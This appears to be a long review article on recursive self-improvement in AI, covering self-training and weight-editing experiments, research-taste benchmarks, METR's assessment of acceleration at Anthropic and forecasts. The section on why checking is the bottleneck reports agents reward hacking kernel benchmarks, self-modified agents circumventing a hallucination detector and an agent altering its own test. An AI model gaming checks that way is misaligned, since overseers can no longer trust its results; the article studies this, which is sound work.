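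Both final grades are also very close to the 0.778 that the main run reached. This may be because every inner agent ran on the same small model, Gemini 3 Flash, and better code can improve its results only up to a limit. If so, a better improver would reach that limit sooner without raising it. Weco has its own scale for self-improvement, and 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the company claims to have reached only the first level above zero, at which self-improvement is more cost-effective than human engineering. The second level requires the improved agent to be a stronger improver.

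### Models that write their own training material

One way to improve a model is to train it on material it has produced itself. R-Zero splits one model into a challenger, which writes problems, and a solver, which answers them. The challenger gets the highest reward for problems that the solver answers correctly about half the time, since problems it always or never gets right teach it little. This raised one small model's average score on mathematics tests by 6.49 points, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. But the system also had to produce the answers used for training. After a few rounds these became less reliable, and the model's scores fell. Zhang and colleagues describe a related danger called model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety.

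SEAL (*Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also gives the model some control over how it learns. When the model reads a new passage, it writes its own study notes, and for some tasks it also chooses settings such as how long to train. An ordinary training program then updates the weights. An outer loop tests the updated model and rewards the kinds of notes that led to the best results. After two rounds, the model's accuracy on questions about new passages had risen from 32.7 to 47.0 per cent. Its notes were more useful for training than those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

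SEAL meets part of the condition for recursive improvement, because the outer loop trains the model to write better training material. The skill is narrow, though, and practising it takes a lot of computation, since the system has to train and test a model to judge each set of notes. Repeated updates also make the model forget what it learned earlier, as in other experiments on continual learning. SEAL's developers suggest keeping most facts in an external memory and changing the weights only for lessons that affect behaviour over the long term.

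### Models that edit weights directly

Hinton found it "really difficult" to improve a network by adjusting its weights by hand. In late 2026, several groups tried giving this job to language models. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, used Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model. It often worked out the answer to a mathematics problem and then repeated itself until it ran out of space. In each session, the model saw its graded answers to practice problems. It could write code to change its weights, and it could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or look at its internal activity. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out every change by reasoning.

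In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8 per cent. It increased one kind of setting by 0.5 in every layer that had it, and fewer answers then ran out of space.

The original model did the editing in all eight of Fan and colleagues' sessions, starting from the original weights each time. The sessions were therefore separate attempts, and the last happened to be the best. Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the sessions, but nobody has tested whether the edited model would have been better than the original at finding a ninth edit.

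A second experiment shows more clearly that the model can diagnose a fault. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with random noise, which left the copy unable to solve any problems. The undamaged model inspected the copy, identified the faulty matrix and capped its extreme values. The copy then solved 33 per cent of new problems, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original. The model had also changed 19 healthy matrices. If it had changed only the faulty one, the copy would have solved 55 per cent. Smaller models failed badly at both tasks. The 9-billion-weight version submitted an edit to itself that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

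Stronger models can also edit weaker ones. GPT-6 Astra edited 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights in a small model that tended to repeat itself, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) added a missing comparison with ordinary training of only 140 weights. That training took a few minutes and raised the score from 15.4 to 39.0 per cent, with a shorter limit on the length of answers. The small model already scored 41 per cent when it answered without first writing out its reasoning, so this training mostly stopped the repetition and added little skill.

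Astra's edit contributed something that low-compute training did not. With a high limit on answer length, it scored 52.1 per cent in Syed's tests, compared with about 46 per cent for the best trained edits. Combining it with a weakened version of one of those edits gave 62.2 per cent. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improved the reasoning, while the trained edit made the model stop when it had finished.

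Direct edits can also be fragile. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) had leading models write edits that taught another model simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. Opus 5.5's edits scored 90.4 per cent on average, slightly more than ordinary training on the same 16 examples. But when the experimenters reworded the prompts, accuracy with Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13 per cent. The unedited model still scored 89 per cent when its prompt included the 16 examples.

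### Improving the tools that build models

AlphaEvolve (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses Gemini models to improve programs. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One program it improved was a kernel (a small program that performs one calculation on a chip) used to train Gemini itself. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the kernel became 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1 per cent.

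These two numbers imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an instant kernel would have saved only about 5 per cent. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a saving of 1 per cent is worth about four days of ordinary progress. AlphaEvolve is still an important example because its improvement helped produce the next model, and a hundred such savings would make a noticeable difference to a laboratory.

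AI can also help improve chips. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims improvements of up to about 14 per cent in a combined measure of a chip's power use, performance and area. This form of self-improvement is much slower, because someone has to manufacture the chip before a model can run on it.

### Why checking is the bottleneck

People still set the goal and the test in all of these experiments, and they limit either the money spent or the number of attempts.

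| System | What people supplied | What proposed the later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding tests, rules for the archive | The modified agents |
| AIDE² | Tasks, hidden scoring, spending limits, both models | The engineers' agent, except in the ignition test |
| SEAL | Passages, test questions, the training program | The model after training |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs to improve, automatic evaluators | Existing Gemini models |
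| Qwen's edits to itself | The problem to fix, practice questions, 20 runs per session | The original model |

The test matters most, because the loop keeps whatever scores well. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often agents raise the score without doing the real job better, which is called reward hacking. They used a kind of task that had played no part in AIDE²'s selection. They asked agents to write faster kernels and showed them how fast each kernel ran by itself, then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the gain remained. A kernel that stored the answer to a repeated test input, for example, would look extremely fast but be useless in training. With the original AIDE² agent, 55 per cent of the 38 cases were reward hacking.

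The rate fell to 39 per cent with the agent from step 47 and 32 per cent with the final agent, even though AIDE² had never selected for a lower rate. Hidden scoring may be the reason, since a trick that raises only the visible score doesn't help an agent get selected. The final agent's rate was also slightly lower than the 39 per cent of the engineers' agent, but the difference is only about three cases. A rate of 32 per cent is still far too high to trust the results without checking them.

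The Darwin Gödel Machine had a similar problem. When its task was to reduce hallucinations (confident false statements), some versions got around the program that detected them instead of making the answers more accurate. AIDE² also changed part of its own test. One scoring program crashed if a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch to prevent this. The patch was helpful, but an agent that can make such changes may also be able to weaken its test.

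Zhang and colleagues review evidence that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Methods based on self-criticism tend to stop helping after a few rounds. Self-improvement has therefore gone furthest in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are available.

Checking is also expensive. It accounted for between 75 and 94 per cent of the cost of self-improvement in a study called *RSI Tax*, according to Huxiu. One way to save money is to test less often. ELITE, a coding agent from November 2026, compares the code of several modified versions and merges the parts that seem compatible, without running each version on coding tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, rose from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's method reached 86.7 per cent but took almost nine times as long.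 ELITE's developers still had to run the merged agent on coding tasks at the end to find out whether it was better.

### Choosing and interpreting experiments

Self-improvement would be harder to limit to narrow tasks if AI became good at research in general. Researchers need practical skills such as programming, as well as what they call taste, which is the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the last two of these abilities in *TasteVal*.

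Jaffe and Sherburn created eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent, Opus 4.8, did the programming in every attempt, which limited how much programming skill affected the comparison. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same conditions. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

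The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

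The quality of the final results has grown much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The two trends are compatible because steady gains in quality can produce exponential gains in the multiplier. For example, if each doubling of compute adds five points to anyone's score, a model that is always five points ahead of the expert can match the expert's final score with half the compute, and one that is ten points ahead needs only a quarter. The multiplier is still useful, since experimental compute may be the scarcest input to AI research, but its doubling every three months doesn't mean that the results become twice as good in that time.

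The models rarely did anything very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the stronger ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the tasks may not have rewarded invention. The experts were better at accounting for chance. In the strongest human attempts, they first measured how much the results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

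Every task also had a clear score, which real research often lacks. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data needed to calculate the score, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and no experts worked under the same conditions, so human performance might have fallen as much. Still, one would expect such a fall if the models rely heavily on quick feedback.

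Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, instead of waiting for the results. It then needed about 28 per cent less chip time, but the total cost was 53 per cent higher. The result is uncertain enough that there may have been no improvement. If the effect is real, a laboratory with too few chips for experiments could make up for some of the shortage by letting its AI researchers think for longer.

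### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

Models do worse when they have to judge an idea without trying it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a set of 92 pairs of research proposals in AI safety. Experienced researchers discussed and scored the proposals, and the set includes only pairs for which they reported strong confidence in their preferences. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another experienced researcher and 50 per cent for guessing.

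Even the 60 per cent may be partly luck, because the test is small. That is about 55 of the 92 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25. Either way, the model is well below the human estimate.

AI does well at safety research when it can measure progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents benchmarks for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce it while keeping the model's other abilities. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

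Feedback most likely explains the contrast. An agent that can test its ideas on a benchmark can propose ten, discard the nine that fail and still finish with a good method, so it doesn't need much judgement if experiments use few resources. TASTE allows no experiments, so an agent can't test its answers and discard the wrong ones. Developers can also train models on thousands of automatically scored tasks, while reliable verdicts on research proposals are rare.

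The tests also use different standards of success. TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would work. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) cites evidence that judgements of ideas often reverse once someone carries out the ideas. A model could therefore score badly on TASTE for disagreeing with mistaken experts, though nothing suggests that this explains most of the gap. *The Tasteful Agent* avoids the problem by asking models to choose between two directions in a long task whose outcome is already on record. A model trained on such choices gave better advice on new tasks, and the success rate of the agent it advised rose from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent. Training can evidently improve this kind of judgement when there is a record of what worked.

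*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares over 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the work of human researchers in four areas. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions that people were pursuing but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI's lowest, relative to human papers, on their chances of success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so the agents don't seem to be finding good ideas that people have overlooked.

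### Has anyone shown acceleration?

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies do not yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". This is a fair reading of the experiments. SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver both support the first conclusion, but neither measured whether successive rounds got faster. The ignition test came closest to measuring this, but its result was inconclusive.

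Nothing from the following two months changes that conclusion. Qwen's edits to itself did not build on one another. TasteVal found rapid progress, but it compared models that companies had produced with large teams, new data and more chips, so the trend can't show how much AI itself contributed.

The survey's conclusion covers only what experiments have established, and is not evidence that acceleration is impossible or far away. In the ignition test, six runs were too few to confirm even an apparent doubling of speed. Most of these experiments also kept the underlying model fixed, which removes the most powerful part of the loop. A more decisive experiment would have AI agents train a new model, have that model run the next round, and compare each new model with its predecessor on the same budget for several generations. Few organisations outside the largest AI companies could afford it.

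## Records from AI companies, and how forecasts have fared

The largest AI companies already use each generation of models to help build the next. According to AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, agents now write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Company records can show how much of the work AI does and how quickly new models improve, but without control groups and equal budgets, it is much harder to work out how far one causes the other.

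### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

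Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data included scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the estimates that Bot Mutiny reports.

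| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously had in nearly two. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Combining many benchmarks into one index also requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa notes that other assumptions fitted the data about equally well. On the public evidence alone, an acceleration of 1.4 times is about as believable as one of 1.9. METR settled on a figure near the top of that range partly because of evidence it couldn't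 publish.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but says this is substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

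Anthropic's employees also disagreed about the cause. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR's assessment found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

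Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. The 80 per cent figure and the absence of bottlenecks are therefore the hardest conclusions for readers to check.

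### Could something else explain the doubling?

A rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a method that had already sped up OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed this in response to METR's report, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024. That year OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained by large-scale reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to work through problems before answering. Its best models' scores on the Epoch index then began to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody had credited coding agents with OpenAI's earlier change.

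This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It can also be tested, because OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents too. If agents were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, one would expect OpenAI to speed up a second time. However, METR's guess of 80 per cent concerns the pace in October 2026 and draws on internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. The pattern in public scores is a good reason to doubt that guess, but it isn't enough to produce a different estimate.

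Another possibility is a one-time jump. A forum user redraws METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and suggests that scores jumped when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, then rose at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz accepts that a jump alone could explain the scores of the public models. That explanation is hard to maintain for the unreleased models, because their scores kept rising quickly afterwards. Adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. A jump followed by a milder acceleration remains possible, and would make extrapolation from the past year unreliable.

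The benchmarks may soon be less help in deciding. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Code, tasks and tokens

The companies publish many other figures about their use of AI. OpenAI's follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), sorts the measures into three groups: inputs such as agent use, the research process, and outputs such as code, experiments and model scores. Most of the dramatic figures concern inputs or code, which are easy to count but several steps away from a better model.

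Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). This percentage does not show who decided what the code should do. An engineer who dictates every function and one who asks an agent to design a whole experiment could both report that AI wrote nearly all their code. The percentage also cannot rise much further, even if AI's role in research grows substantially.

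The volume of code has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day as in earlier years. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". According to the October filing, the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The baselines differ, but that is still a huge change in a few months, and nothing in METR's results suggests that research sped up nearly as much. Some of the increase may come from agents writing long programs where a person would have written short ones.

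Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that the eightfold figure implies a large gain in research productivity. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree. A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. Suppose

research output = (code)^c × (everything else)^(1 − c),

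where c is the importance of code and everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^c, which is 2.8 if c is a half, 2 if it is a third and 1.5 if it is a fifth. If half of the new code is padding, the increase in useful code is only fourfold, and the three figures fall to 2, 1.6 and 1.3. The assumption about quality therefore matters as much as the formula.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic also gives each new model the same research task, which is to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Speedup is a better measure of ability than lines of code, because faster code is useful however long it is. But the test covers only one kind of task, which can be scored automatically, and a large gain in one program may save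 very little time in a full training run, as it did with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26 per cent

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

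The ratings follow a scale that Epoch AI proposed, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "AI-led", one level below the top, means that AI does most of the task from a broad instruction while people supervise. More than 90 per cent of the work that Anthropic measured involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

This index improves on counting code by including other parts of research, but it does not show how much each task matters to the final model. If AI led 26 of 100 equally long tasks and people led the other 74, one of those 74 might be the choice of what to train next, which could affect the result more than all the other tasks combined. Another weakness is that Claude rates its own contribution. But a bias that was the same in February and August would not easily explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent.

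Anthropic also uses AI for much of the supervision. IT之家 reports that agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system flags about 100,000 conversation records a week, and people review about 50 of the most urgent. So people may "supervise" work without having looked at it in detail.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research questions under this definition, and OpenAI judged its own success. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

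By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. This figure measures effort, so a day an agent spends on a bad idea counts as much as a day spent on a good one.

Token counts have the same weakness. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role, who is very unlikely to have done 13 times as much legal work. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

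### People misjudge their own speed

Much of the other evidence about productivity comes from asking people how much AI helps them. A randomised trial by METR gives a strong reason to be cautious about trusting their answers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by about 20 per cent.

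METR's follow-up study, reported in February 2026, suggested the opposite, but less conclusively. With newer tools, developers from the original trial took about 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4 per cent less. Both results were also compatible with no effect. Many developers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the study may have underestimated the benefit.

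Neither trial contradicts METR's assessment of Anthropic. The first tested the tools of early 2025, months before the acceleration began. Both measured how long developers took to complete ordinary software tasks, which misses the benefit to an AI company when its researchers can run experiments they would previously have skipped. The trials do cast doubt on self-reports, because developers who believed they had cut their time by a fifth had actually taken a fifth longer.

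In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about the speed of people's work and its value. Participants reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts instead of one has worked much faster, but the extra nine may be worth little. Participants also estimated in retrospect that the gain in March 2025 had been 1.3 times, although the randomised trial from about that time had found a slowdown.

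Anthropic has relied on staff surveys in its safety assessments. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February risk report, found that one such survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but based this partly on other evidence.

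By October, Anthropic's staff said in informal emoji polls on Slack that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour speed-up

Cotra, a researcher at METR who had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence, reached a similar number by a different method. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she starts from the doubled pace and estimates how much faster the researchers must be working to produce it.

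Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth of efficiency.

Suppose that training compute and efficiency each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while training compute still contributes one, efficiency has to contribute three, three times its old rate. If efficiency had contributed two-thirds of the original growth, it would need to grow 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes.

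Next, she assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so

research effort = √(labour × experimental compute).

If experimental compute grows no faster than before, doubling research effort takes a fourfold labour speed-up, and tripling it takes a ninefold one.

Cotra's last step concerns diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, and the number of human researchers is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. She thinks the labour speed-up may be about tenfold after several months of this, though she considers much higher or lower figures plausible.

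A tenfold speed-up would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had used the same strict definition in April 2026, and described even a fourfold speed-up at Anthropic as very unlikely.

The conclusion depends heavily on METR's starting figure. In the table, AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration, efficiency previously provided half of the growth, and labour and experimental compute matter equally. The calculation does not include Cotra's adjustment for diminishing returns.

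| Overall pace (earlier pace = 1) | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Growth of efficiency (earlier rate = 1) | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |

The sixfold figure also depends on labour's assumed share of research effort. If that share were two-thirds instead of half, the figure would fall to just under four, and if it were a third, the figure would rise above 14. If labour could not replace experiments at all, no speed-up in labour could produce the extra progress by itself. If nostalgebraist is right that reasoning training explains the change, the calculation's starting assumption is wrong.

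Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is surprisingly close to the staff's twelvefold estimate. The agreement is weak support, because her figure could easily be several times higher or lower and the poll was so informal. It is much safer to conclude, as she does more generally, that if AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the speed of researchers, because researchers are only one of the things that progress depends on.

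### Is the feedback now self-sustaining?

Cotra also observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on the Epoch index had raised research productivity by about 9 per cent, short of the roughly 15 per cent needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Their estimate and METR's can both be right, because AI tools might double the pace of research once without causing it to keep accelerating.

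The two estimates also cover different periods and use different data. Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, stopped at Opus 4.8 and relied on what staff reported about their own productivity. METR compared the year after October 2025 with the period before it and had data on newer, unreleased models.

Cunningham and colleagues' test covered a rise of 16 points and would have required a nearly twelvefold gain, which looks close to Cotra's tenfold speed-up. Anthropic's models have improved since. If the best internal models were another four points higher, the required gain would be about 22-fold. A tenfold speed-up would fall short of that, though by less than the difference between 9 and 15 per cent might suggest, given how uncertain both figures are.

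*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the self-improvement loop into three stages. In the first, better models supply more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in ability seems to have brought a large increase in labour.

In the second stage, extra labour has to increase total research effort without a matching increase in chips. Davidson argues that a roughly twofold acceleration without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, in which labour hardly helps unless compute grows with it. A weaker bottleneck could still appear later, and the result doesn't show how far new algorithms depend on ever larger models.

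Davidson's view of the third stage, in which research effort produces better models, has changed only a little. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should change their view more, because they would have to conclude that the same research effort now yields more progress than expected.

He expects full automation of AI research sooner than before but is only moderately more confident that it would lead to an intelligence explosion, which he says "still could go either way". This is sensible, because METR measured a change in speed between two periods, while a self-sustaining loop would show up as further increases in speed even if compute stayed on its earlier trend. Measuring a third period would be much more informative than measuring the second more precisely.

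### The company controls the evidence

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why outsiders might want to see the underlying evidence. Brinsa reports that in the public version, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

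A factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It concludes that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

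Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious reason, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly, but a company could also use it to withhold embarrassing evidence. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something important, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

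Bot Mutiny describes other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

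Anthropic's interests could bias its figures in either direction. Tom's Hardware notes that the company published unaudited figures about Claude's coding days after it filed to go public, when evidence of rapid progress might attract investors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a co-ordinated slowdown, and evidence of acceleration supports that case. But a company about to cross its own safety threshold has a reason to report a lower figure. The public wording of the August risk report sounded more reassuring than the private analysis, so it would be a mistake to assume that companies always exaggerate their progress.

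Wider access would help more than guessing at motives. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and verify key measures. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full METR report. Until someone independent can examine the redacted material, METR's doubling is best treated as the considered judgement of well-informed people, which is much stronger evidence than a company's press release but weaker than a result that others can reproduce.

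### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters were considering this kind of acceleration before anyone had measured it. In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, AI experts gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events, gave 8 per cent. Both probabilities now look low, since METR's central estimate for one company is about a twofold acceleration, but the deadline is still some way off and neither forecast has failed. Even if the tripling happens, it will be only weak evidence that the experts are better forecasters, because they thought it just two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did.

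Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is much higher, though METR said it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. Mowshowitz also says the acceleration is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario that many readers had considered far too fast.

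Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

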